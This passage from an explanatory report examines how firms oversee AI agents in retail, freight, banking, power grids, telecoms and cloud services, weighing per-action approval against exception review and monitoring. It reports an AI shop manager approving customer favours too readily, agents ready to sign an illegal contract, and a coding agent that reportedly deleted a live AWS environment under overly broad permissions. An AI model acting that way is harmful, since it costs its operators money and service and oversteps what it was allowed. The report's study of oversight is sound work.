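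For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions. But Claudius still could not pay for stock, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Cash's approval therefore mattered mostly for prices and for favours to customers, such as refunds.

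The shop began to make money, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Cash, the shop's AI manager, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more. A high approval rate could be right if most requests were reasonable, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled while Cash was in charge, and both cost the shop the whole payment. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because the models, tools and instructions also changed, and employees grew tired of asking for deals.

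Anthropic attributes part of the problem to both agents running on the same model and so sharing many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents had the separate roles that separation of duties requires, but their judgement was not independent. A manager built on a different model might have caught the problem, though it could still have been too eager to please.

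Set procedures helped Claudius more than the manager did. Anthropic instructed it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent can still be worth adding because its reviews are cheap. If 2% of orders are wrong and worthless, with no refunds, as assumed earlier, a five-cent review that catches only one error in 100 saves an average of eight cents on a $400 order. The agent isn't a substitute for a person on large orders, though. On a $40,000 order, it would save an average of $8, while a person who caught half the errors would save an average of $400 for about $5 of their time.

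## Logistics: agents that quote, book and track freight

Many companies use a freight broker to arrange trucks for their goods. The broker finds a carrier and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges. C.H. Robinson, the largest freight broker in the United States, uses AI agents at most stages of a shipment. Its employees mainly set up the agents beforehand and handle the cases the agents can't resolve, so the company combines advance authorisation with exception review.

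C.H. Robinson managed about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers in 2025 and had 11,855 employees at the end of the year, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). It owns very little transport equipment and relies on more than 450,000 outside carriers. Much of the work is therefore passing information between customers and carriers, often by email or phone.

### One shipment, step by step

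Suppose a furniture maker wants to send six pallets of chairs to a shop in another state. The pallets won't fill a truck, so they will travel "less than truckload" (LTL), on a vehicle that may carry freight from as many as 20 shippers.

The furniture maker emails C.H. Robinson for a price. An agent gets one from the company's pricing engine and emails it back about half a minute later. No employee approves the quote first, although the company's slides from May 2026 include a "Human in the Loop" in this process (C.H. Robinson, 2026). The customer's account team sets a pricing strategy in advance and gives feedback afterwards to improve later quotes. If the price is too low, the company may have to choose between losing money on the shipment and disappointing the customer.

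The furniture maker then emails an order. A second agent extracts the details and enters them in the company's transport system. The account team configures the models that do this, but the slides show no approval of individual orders. A mistake here can spread further than a bad quote, because the agents handling later steps work from the same record. If the agent enters Thursday instead of Tuesday, those agents may all use the wrong day.

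The software then chooses and requests an appointment time, using a separate automation model that the account team maintains for each location. A full-truckload job appears only after this step on the board where carriers look for work. The slides also list agents that assign carriers, but do not specify whether an employee confirms their choices.

The company says one agent collected 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call in September 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). A second agent uses that information to update the company's platform.

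If nobody confirms that the carrier collected the chairs, an agent phones the carrier to ask. If the carrier gives a pickup time, that answer goes into the tracking record. If the carrier says the chairs weren't ready, another agent decides what to do next, possibly sending a truck back. The slides show a third branch for other answers, which appears to lead to an employee under the label "Human in the Loop/Exception Management".

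The same label covers both feedback on quotes and the handling of unusual calls. Only the handling of unusual calls is exception review, and it depends on the agent noticing that something is unusual. If the carrier confirms the pickup of a different shipment and the agent records it as the pickup of the chairs, no employee has a reason to check, and the chairs could stay at the factory until the shop asks where they are.

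### What the company's figures can show

The table collects the company's claims from its releases, its slides and an interview with its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, in McKinsey's *The Exchange*.

| Task | Before agents | With agents | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck freight quote by email | Not given | 32 seconds | More than 1 million quotes by April 2025 |
| Truckload order by email | Up to 4 hours | 90 seconds | About 5,500 orders a day in 2025 |
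| Appointment | Not given | 1 minute | 43,000 locations |
| Missed LTL pickup | Staff phoned carriers and checked their websites | Agents do 95% of checks | Hundreds of shipments a day |
| Air freight quote | 1 day | 2 to 3 minutes | Part of 80,000 air and ocean quotes |
| Ocean freight quote | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 minutes | Part of the same 80,000 |

Some of C.H. Robinson's claims are at least consistent with one another. In an October 2024 release, the company put the average time to type in one load at seven minutes. At 5,500 orders a day, that comes to about 640 hours. The company says its order agent saves 600 hours a day, which suggests that it counted almost all the typing time as saved and deducted little for the time employees spend correcting the agent's mistakes.

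C.H. Robinson (2026) says its agents for missed pickups save more than 350 hours a day and resolve "hundreds" of shipments. These figures are harder to reconcile, because even with 1,000 shipments the saving would be 21 minutes each, three times as long as it takes to type in an order. Staff may well have spent that long on hold, or the agents may make many checks that don't lead to a resolved shipment. The company also reports 42% fewer unnecessary return trips. That figure is more useful than the share of checks automated because it measures whether the freight moved better, but the company doesn't give the number of trips before or after.

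C.H. Robinson has become much more productive by its own measures. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast* reports that shipments per person per day in the company's North American trucking division rose 40% from the end of 2022 to October 2025. C.H. Robinson (2026) put the division's productivity gain at more than 60% by the second quarter of 2026. If that also refers to shipments per person, each shipment now takes about 38% less staff time. However, FreightWaves also mentions a broader efficiency measure that had already risen 55%, so the 40% and 60% figures may not be comparable.

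The agents don't account for all of this improvement. C.H. Robinson built its first one in 2023, after the comparison's starting point, and has also reorganised its work and restructured its business. Its financial results are consistent with higher productivity. Adjusted operating income rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, despite weak demand for freight. STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026) adds that adjusted gross profit per metric tonne of air freight rose 28.5% in the third quarter. Better pricing or a change in the market could also raise profits, so neither result isolates the effect of AI.

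C.H. Robinson reported "more than 30" agents in its February 2026 annual report and "hundreds" in its slides from May, perhaps partly because it began to count the smaller agents within each system. C.H. Robinson (2025) reported that its agents had completed more than 3 million tasks by April 2025, including 1 million orders.

### Why staff don't check every step

C.H. Robinson's transport services earned about $2.6 billion in adjusted gross profit in 2025, or roughly $70 per shipment. If an employee spent five minutes each on checking the quote, the order, the appointment and a tracking update, the checks would cost $20 at the office manager's rate of $5 for five minutes, more than a quarter of that $70.

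Most mistakes are fairly cheap to correct. If 2% of orders had the wrong pickup time and each mistake wasted a $100 trip, checking every order perfectly would cost $5 per order and save an average of $2. It makes more sense to let the agent proceed and have an employee handle the missed pickups it can't resolve.

The calculation changes for a $200,000 load of electronics. If a thief posing as a carrier would otherwise take one such load in 1,000, and an employee checking carriers caught half of these thefts, the checks would save an average of $100 per load before any insurance payout. C.H. Robinson offers carriers cash advances of up to 60% when they pick up a load, so an impostor might also take some of the broker's money.

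But the broker may not bear most of the loss. According to the annual report, a freight broker in North America isn't legally liable if its customers' cargo is lost or damaged, although C.H. Robinson may agree in a contract to accept liability up to a fixed maximum. Railways generally limit their liability to between $100,000 and $250,000 per shipment. A customer with a very valuable load therefore has more reason than the broker to want a person to check the carrier, and may have to ask for this in the contract.

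Dangerous goods need a rule based on their type, because a value threshold would miss cheap ones such as a drum of solvent. An accident with the solvent can injure people or contaminate land, and the annual report warns that hazardous materials could increase the company's exposure to claims. For an order agent, overlooking the word "flammable" in an attachment is a much worse mistake than getting the pickup time wrong.

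### Ocean freight and customs

On 26 October 2026, C.H. Robinson announced agents for ocean shipping, air freight and customs work. Ocean quotes are more complicated than truck quotes. For a shipment from Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means, and another checks terminal websites and emails every day for fee changes. If a customer in Germany doesn't name a port, an agent can suggest Hamburg, Bremerhaven or Rotterdam. A single shipping task can involve more than a dozen agents.

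People can easily correct an agent's poor suggestion while it is still a quote. Once the container is on a ship, they may have to wait until the end of a 15-to-35-day voyage to fix the mistake. It therefore makes more sense for an employee to check the route at booking than at quoting, at least when the agent chose the port.

The booking agents are also much newer. They launched in China in August 2026, and the company expects to have them running worldwide in early 2027. It had earlier spent about ten years trying to automate ocean and air booking requests with online forms and data connections, but automated only about 5% of them. This was difficult because the customer's suppliers usually make the bookings, and one customer may have 50 suppliers. Agents can read requests from all of them, so the company doesn't first have to persuade each supplier to adopt a standard form.

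Employees keep a larger role in customs work. Agents and other software sort more than four dozen types of documents, extract data from them and ask for missing ones. Customs brokers then handle the critical validation and compliance steps. The company reports that this has cut the time spent by 23% so far. This measures something different from the 95% of missed-pickup checks that agents now do, but one would expect a smaller saving where people still make the final checks.

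A mistake in a customs declaration can have legal consequences even if the shipment is worth little. If an agent puts a product in the wrong tariff category, the importer may pay the wrong duty on every delivery until somebody notices. C.H. Robinson, which is licensed by US Customs and Border Protection, warns in its annual report that breaking the rules could lead to large fines or the loss of its permits. The company therefore has a strong regulatory reason to keep its brokers involved, whereas its decision not to review each truck quote is commercial.

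### Choosing a carrier

C.H. Robinson arranges many shipments, and most arrive safely. When it selects a US trucking firm, it checks that the firm has a licence, insurance and federal authority to operate. Software can do much of this checking, but a firm that passes may still be unsafe.

A lawsuit over a 2021 crash shows how much money can be at stake when a freight broker hires a carrier. A truck belonging to Lupus Superior, a carrier hired by the broker C.H. Robinson, ran into stopped traffic in Mississippi, and three people died. *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that a Texas jury found the broker, the carrier and the driver negligent in July 2026 and assigned the broker the largest share of responsibility. The $604 million verdict is advisory, and C.H. Robinson plans to appeal. The company built its first AI agent two years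 after the crash, so an agent did not cause it.

C.H. Robinson points out that Lupus Superior had a "Satisfactory" federal safety rating and had delivered nearly 270 loads for its customers. The brokers' trade association adds that the jury saw safety data that regulators don't release to brokers. Human approval would have added little if the employee had seen only the rating. But Rob Carpenter, a safety consultant, argues that public records contained warning signs, including repeated suspensions of the carrier's operating authority for lapsed insurance filings, though some of the violations he cites date from after the crash. Software could search for warning signs like these and refer the carrier to an employee before assigning it a load.

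Carpenter also distinguishes a carrier's safety from its identity. He says C.H. Robinson vets carriers through Highway, an identity-verification service that helps against fraud such as double brokering, where a company accepts a load and passes it to another carrier without permission. An identity check would not detect safety problems such as worn brakes.

Brokers now have more reason to look for both problems. Earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport*, another case involving C.H. Robinson, that federal law doesn't automatically protect brokers from claims that they negligently hired an unsafe carrier. The Loadstar's *CH Robinson spoils the bull party* estimates that the ruling exposes about 28,000 US truck brokers to such claims. The ruling doesn't require a person to approve each carrier, but it makes a careless choice more expensive, whether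 an employee or an agent makes it.

The plaintiffs in the Lupus Superior case also allege that the driver told C.H. Robinson he was too sick to continue. Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case* reports their claim that the broker let the delivery go ahead. Tracking agents may now handle messages like the driver's. An agent whose job is to collect arrival times could record a two-hour delay correctly but leave out the reason. To prevent this, a broker could have the agent transfer the driver to an employee at once whenever a call mentions illness, an accident or danger, even if the driver expects to arrive on time.

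## Bank and finance back offices

BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves assets for other financial firms, uses AI agents to repair payment instructions and draft replies to clients. A person checks the corrected payment or the reply before it goes out, whereas C.H. Robinson's agents send freight quotes without review. BNY also has more to lose, since it moves about $2.5 trillion a day and one misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

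The most detailed account of BNY's agents is Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, published in May 2026. Microsoft sells BNY cloud services and office software, so it benefits if the project looks successful. BNY calls the agents "digital employees", and each has a login, a number in the staff directory and a human supervisor.

### One payment and one email

BNY uses an AI agent to repair incomplete payment instructions. Staff used to make thousands of these repairs a day, and the scripted bots the bank tried first needed almost as much work as they saved. If a client asks BNY to pay a supplier in York but leaves out the country, the agent reads the address and uses a mapping service to work out whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

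If the address has only a common street name, the map may show matches in more than one country. The agent could choose the wrong one and still produce a valid code. The reviewer therefore needs to see the client's original instruction beside the correction. Without it, she can confirm only that the place exists.

A second agent handles clients' emails about payments, including those that arrive overnight in New York. When a client asks why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent assesses how urgent the message is, collects records from several systems and drafts an answer.

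| Agent | What it reads | What it prepares | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment repair | The address and map data | A corrected payment | A person reviews the payment |
| Client enquiries | The client's email and internal records | A reply | A manager reviews the draft before it goes out |
| Code repair | The bank's software | A patch that fixes a weakness | A manager approves the patch |

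The last row comes from Allwork.Space's *New York Bank Adds AI "Digital Employees"* (2025). All three are examples of per-action approval, which BNY appears to have chosen for itself.

Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* reports that BNY keeps each copy of an agent within one narrow team so it doesn't see too much information. The enquiry agent needs wider access than the payment agent because it has to search several systems. Its draft could quote a transfer from another client with a similar name, and a reviewer who reads only for tone would miss the error.

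The supervisor listed in the staff directory probably isn't the person who checks each item. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that Rachel Lewis, then head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, described the supervisor's job as training the agent, controlling its quality and assessing its performance, according to El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026). His example was an agent nicknamed Payment Pete. This monitoring is in addition to the review of each payment.

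### What the time savings leave open

Lewis says payment checks that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds. If the 30 seconds include the human review, the reviewer has very little time to notice that the agent chose the wrong York. If the review takes additional time, the saving is smaller than the difference between those figures.

BNY also reports that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Faster investigations could explain this even if just as many payments go wrong. If 1,000 investigations begin every day and each takes five days, 5,000 are open at a time. If each takes one day, 1,000 are open, which is 80% fewer. Clients would still benefit from the faster answers.

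Managers track the agents on a dashboard that includes missed transactions and how often reviewers approve the work. When reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's responses, the team concluded that the responses weren't wrong and that reviewers were holding on to old habits, so it responded with coaching and retraining. The team may have been right, but coaching reviewers to reject less will raise the approval rate whether or not the agent improves, so a bank also needs to check a sample of approved payments for errors.

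Some back-office work involves too many items for people to review each one. BNY uses software that reads handwriting to process more than 500,000 cheque images a day. Checking every image for five seconds would take almost 700 hours of staff time a day. Microsoft doesn't say which images a person reviews, though reviewing only the exceptions would be the obvious method.

### More agents, with similar limits

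BNY had dozens of digital employees in June 2025 and more than 100 by October, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reports 134 in February 2026, alongside about 48,100 people. In April the bank said it had about 140, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). A manager at its subsidiary BNY Pershing told a conference there were 160, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. He may have counted differently, since Microsoft describes a digital employee as a "super agent" made of several agents.

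In November, PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* reported that BNY ran more than 400 "AI-enabled solutions". In April the bank had listed about 220 such solutions separately from its digital employees, so the 400 doesn't mean the number of digital employees has tripled.

The agents' range of tasks has grown faster than their authority. In mid-2025 BNY had two types, for code and payment instructions. By May 2026 others were answering clients' questions, reconciling accounts and looking for anomalies, and Vince says the agents can communicate with one another. He said in November 2025 that they worked autonomously but people reviewed their work (ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'* (2025)). According to the Microsoft account from six months later, a person still reviews payments and replies.

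In *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, Forrester attributes the bank's progress to building a common platform first, then training its people and only then automating their tasks. A new agent at BNY has to pass sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk assessments before it starts work. These steps can keep out a badly designed agent, but they can't show a reviewer whether a particular payment is correct. Forrester also cites the bank's strong 2025 profits, which had many other causes.

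### Goldman Sachs's agents for accounting and onboarding

Goldman Sachs announced a more ambitious project in February 2026. Engineers from Anthropic had spent six months at the bank developing Claude-based agents for trade accounting and for vetting new clients. Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said the work was "in the early stages" and the agents would launch "soon" (OODA Loop, *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*). There appear to be no public reports since then that either agent has gone live.

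In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Argenti says ordinary software isn't enough because its fixed rules can handle most transactions but not all. A bank with hundreds of millions of transactions a day still has to deal with the 1% that don't fit. He puts these exceptions in the thousands, but 1% of 100 million is a million, which is too many for people to examine each one closely.

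Client vetting involves many small judgements. Suppose a company applies for an account and its documents show that the owner's husband also has a stake. The agent has to recognise that he needs an identity check too. If it overlooks him, nothing in the file shows the human reviewer that a check is missing.

Trade accounting is easier to check. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, points out that if Claude reads a settlement amount from a document, ordinary software can compare it with the ledger. He adds that Claude extracts and compares data, people make the final decisions, and the bank's accounting and compliance systems remain the official record.

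Argenti expects the same staff to handle five to ten times as many cases. An analyst who now vets ten clients in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. At ten times the caseload, she would have less than five minutes. That could be enough if the agent has done the reading well and shows its sources, as Anthropic says Claude does, but she would not have time to repeat the work herself.

Argenti also disagrees that people are better than software at sensing fraud. He says people are easy to fool, especially after lunch or late in a shift, and that the best defence combines people and software. His point about tired employees also applies to the people who approve an agent's work.

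NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers* reports that Goldman updated its internal guidance in October 2026, taking Claude Code and similar tools away from most staff outside engineering. The rule doesn't cover the accounting and vetting agents. BNY, by contrast, says more than half of its employees build agents for their own work.

Other banks' figures also mix current use with forecasts. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays already processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude. It also reports that the software company FIS and Amalgamated Bank expect FIS's anti-money-laundering agent to cut the time for each investigation at the bank by about 98%. In a June survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 51% of banks were testing agents, but this doesn't show how many use them every day.

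### Accounts payable, from invoice to payment

Accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers, is one of the most common places for agents outside banking too. In the Forrester survey for Zycus, it came second only to the analysis of spending. The work has four steps:

1. **Invoice capture.** The agent reads an emailed invoice and records the supplier, the amount, the due date and the bank account.
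2. **Matching.** Software compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record.
3. **Exception handling.** If they disagree, the agent looks for the cause and suggests a solution.
4. **Payment release.** Someone with authority over the company's bank account approves a batch of payments.

Matching catches many mistakes made in the first step. If the agent reads $4,500 as $45,000, the invoice no longer matches the order and the payment stops. But matching doesn't catch a false bank account. A thief who poses as a supplier and sends "new bank details" can have a genuine invoice paid to himself, because the order, delivery and price are all correct. An employee can prevent this by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. The agent shouldn't be able to change the account number before she has made that call.

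Companies usually keep people in charge of the last two steps. Most leaders in the same survey expected people to keep control of exceptions. PYMNTS found that 43% of finance chiefs at firms using or testing agents would give the agents moderate access to company systems with human approval, and none would give them full access.

Approval at the last step can be weak. A finance manager who spends ten minutes on a batch of 300 payments has two seconds for each. She may notice an unusually large total but not one altered account number. She would do better if the software listed new suppliers, changed accounts and unusual amounts first, so she could spend the ten minutes on those.

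Auditors care about these steps because they have to judge whether a company's controls work, and they can't inspect every payment. If 1% of payments were wrong, a random sample of 25 would miss them all about 78% of the time. Auditors therefore also look for evidence of the control, such as who approved a payment, when, and whether that person had the authority. In the United States, listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and most large ones need an outside auditor's opinion on them. The controls must be effective, but the law doesn't require a person to approve each invoice.

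An agent can spoil this evidence if it works under an employee's login, because the records will show her approving payments she never saw. Giving the agent its own login, as BNY does, avoids the problem. Agents are also harder to test than fixed software, because they may handle the same exception differently the next time. Earlier test results may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model.

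### What financial supervisors require

The 2026 oversight report from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, lists the risks that AI agents act "without human validation and approval" and exceed the authority the user meant to give them. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A payment clerk may know, for instance, that by "York" a certain client always means the town in Western Australia, even though nobody wrote this down.

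None of this forbids an agent from acting alone. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that firms "may want to consider" the measures FINRA suggests for agents. FINRA's report creates no new rules but will guide the regulator's examinations, according to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*.

The binding duties come from older rules. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* explains that the existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep the firm within the law. DLA Piper understands FINRA to expect "at least some level of human oversight and/or modified quality control testing" when a firm uses generative AI. Because of the "and/or", a firm could argue that regular testing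 makes approval of every action unnecessary.

A firm needs records to show that its supervision works. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the practices FINRA describes for generative AI, which include logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use and when. These records would also help the auditor whose March test might be out of date.

FINRA's Rule 2210 does require human approval beforehand. A senior supervisor, called a principal, must approve most retail communications, meaning material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If an agent writes a newsletter for a broker's customers, a principal generally has to approve it before it goes out. In July 2026 FINRA proposed to let each firm decide, based on risk, which communications need this approval. Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* (2026) reports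 that firms that drop the approval would have to train staff and monitor the communications. Retail research reports would still need a principal's approval. The proposal would move many communications from per-action approval to monitoring at a time when agents make it easier to write more of them.

FINRA's rules cover the brokerage businesses of BNY and Goldman, but they don't govern how BNY's bank repairs a payment. The position in Singapore and the United Kingdom also depends on the difference between guidance and law:

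| Supervisor and text | What it asks of firms | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Consider measures against the risks of agents | No |
| FINRA, Rule 3110 | Maintain a reasonably designed system of supervision | Yes |
| FINRA, Rule 2210 | Have a principal approve most retail communications | Yes, with a proposal to relax it |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI guidelines | Match controls to the risk of each use of AI | No |
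| UK Financial Conduct Authority, senior managers regime | Make named managers responsible for parts of the business | Yes |

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk, including agents, for all financial institutions. A firm would keep a list of its AI systems and assess each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. An agent that can release payments would therefore need stricter controls than one that only drafts them. Breaking a MAS guideline isn't an offence, but MAS can take it into account when assessing how risky a firm is.

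The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. When a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can act against the senior manager responsible for that area if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Neither rule requires a bank to approve each of an agent's actions, but a manager who may have to defend her decisions to the FCA has a personal reason to ask what the agent can do without her staff's involvement and to record the answer.

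## Power grids, telecom networks and cloud services

Operators of power grids, telecom networks and cloud services give AI agents different amounts of control. In California, agents check requests to take power equipment out of service, but they can't switch anything on or off. Some telecom companies let software change network settings to meet goals that engineers set beforehand. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, an agent with an engineer's permissions reportedly deleted part of a live system in December 2025. A short circuit on a power line can cause damage before anyone has read the alarm, whereas a bank such as BNY can hold a doubtful payment until somebody has looked at it.

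### California's grid: agents read, operators decide

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Companies that own power lines and generators send it a request before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. The industry calls these planned shutdowns "outages", although customers normally keep their power. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO, compares checking these requests to airport security, because staff must verify every entry and one error can have serious consequences.

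CAISO's agents are part of Genie, a system from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes what each one does. Suppose a utility wants to take a transformer out of service on Tuesday, and a note at the end of its request mentions that a nearby line will be off too:

1. One agent looks for important terms in the request and the note, using CAISO's own dictionary, and flags possible discrepancies.
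2. A second agent searches past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures.
3. A third combines the results into a nightly report.
4. An employee reads the report, checks the request and decides what to do about it.

The dictionary matters because the industry uses many abbreviations. To a grid operator, "COI" means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link, but a general chatbot might take it to mean a certificate of insurance.

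None of these agents opens a switch or changes a generator's output. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say that Genie's suggestions are advisory and that operators keep the final decision. CAISO appears to have chosen this per-action approval itself. OATI also lists "autonomous" agents, but these analyse, monitor and advise. They are autonomous in that an event can start them without anyone asking a question.

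CAISO still called the project a pilot in its *California ISO 2025 Year in Review*. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it is now in daily use. He is a senior vice-president at OATI, so he has an interest in the project's success, but his account draws on a 2026 conference talk by Gopinathan.

According to Khuhro, CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day for the western region, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. If those hours cover only the new requests, each gets about three and a half minutes. Each night, Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. People still review the requests in the morning, so Genie doesn't save all 40 hours.

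Khuhro reports results on speed and convenience, not accuracy. If the agent misses the note about the second line, the reviewer gets the request without a warning. She may still notice the problem, but she is less likely to if she spends most of her three and a half minutes on requests that the agent flagged. When the conference audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the agents with older methods and keeping people as a backup. CAISO could also ask staff to review a random sample of requests without seeing Genie's report, then count what the staff and Genie each missed.

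Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities, divides the work similarly, using agents from AWS to prepare studies of whether the grid can take a new power plant. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that ordinary physics-based software runs the simulations and engineers make all final decisions. AWS says the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process, so saving two weeks barely shortens the wait by itself. However, it could let the same engineers complete more studies.

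Other grid operators use machine learning to advise their staff but leave them in control. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, describes systems that give staff recommendations during critical moments. Those staff have less time to question a recommendation than a CAISO employee reviewing next week's maintenance.

### Telecom networks: six levels of autonomy

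Telecom companies have gone further in letting software act. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* gives the practical reason: one operator may run millions of cells (the areas its masts cover) and receive more alarms in a day than its control room staff can read. If an engineer had to approve every response, many alarms would go unanswered.

TM Forum, the telecom industry's main association for network management, grades networks from level 0 to level 5. The table shows what each level means when a mobile mast stops working.

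| Level | How the network responds | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | It raises an alarm | Find the fault and change settings by hand |
| 1: assisted | Scripts carry out single steps | Start each script |
| 2: partial | Software handles some faults by fixed rules | Write the rules and handle the rest |
| 3: conditional | Software finds the likely cause and helps choose a response | Oversee the decision |
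| 4: high | Software chooses a response and carries it out | Set goals and limits beforehand |
| 5: full | Software runs every service and part of the network | Nothing in normal operation |

At level 4, people authorise the software's actions in advance. An engineer sets a goal, such as keeping dropped calls in a district below 1%, and the software decides how to meet it. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, which reproduces wording from the mobile standards body 3GPP, specifies that people define how the system handles such goals. A TM Forum report published by the network equipment maker Nokia calls the step from level 3 to level 4 a significant leap. When the report appeared, most operators were between levels 2 and 3.

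More telecom operators now claim level 4, but usually for only one part of the network. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* quotes a March 2026 TM Forum report as saying that operators are declaring level 4 "in specific network domains". A company can reach level 4 in repairing radio faults while its engineers still plan new masts by hand. TM Forum also presented 37 certifications in November 2025, but these were for progress towards level 4, not necessarily for reaching it.

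Google makes one of the highest claims of autonomy. It runs a worldwide network for its own services and its cloud customers, though it isn't a phone company. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* reports that Google Cloud showed a workshop how its methods can operate at "levels 4–5", with minimal human intervention. That description fits level 4 better, because people still set goals and limits at that level, whereas level 5 needs no human involvement.

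TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value* describes a demonstration project in which AI agents respond to a network fault. One agent investigates the fault and queries a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the network, to find the cause. Agents that use a language model then write a plan, and the system automatically starts cell outage compensation, in which neighbouring masts typically change their power or antenna angle to cover the gap. Nobody approves the change, but engineers can monitor the system by tracing each action afterwards.

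The agent only decides when to start the compensation process, which can exist without a language model. If the digital twin is out of date and the agent identifies the wrong mast as faulty, neighbouring masts may adjust for a gap that doesn't exist. Some customers then get a weaker signal until an engineer or the software restores the old settings. This mistake does fairly little harm, which helps explain why a telecom company might accept more autonomy here than CAISO does.

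An agent that could install new software on every mast would be far more dangerous, even if the company set its goal in the same way. The level alone doesn't show which changes an agent can make. At the workshop where Google presented its methods, security experts from the Spanish operator Telefónica listed 15 risks of using agents in networks, including prompt injection and manipulation of an agent's goals. They recommended encryption, auditable records and human validation.

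The telecom industry has only recently agreed on how to measure network autonomy. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* says that companies were unsure where to invest because they lacked a common measure, and that TM Forum built an evaluation tool to address this. TM Forum's members include operators that want a high grade and the suppliers that sell them the technology, so a regulator would probably want to see the list of permitted actions as well as the grade.

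### The AWS interruption and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, customers in one AWS region lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports that the outage was in mainland China and lasted about 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, a coding agent that AWS had launched in July.

According to the Financial Times, AWS engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". That can be a reasonable way to repair an unused test system, but on a live system customers lose the service until the new copy works. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people who knew about the matter, and that AWS never published its internal report.

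The Financial Times article, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, says AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it. The article also describes a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools, which Amazon says did not affect any service its customers use.

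Amazon denies that AI caused the December interruption. It blames a role whose permissions were misconfigured and too broad, and says the same error could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. It adds that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. In a wire report carried by the radio station WIXX, a spokesperson described the interruption as brief, which would be an understatement if it lasted 13 hours.

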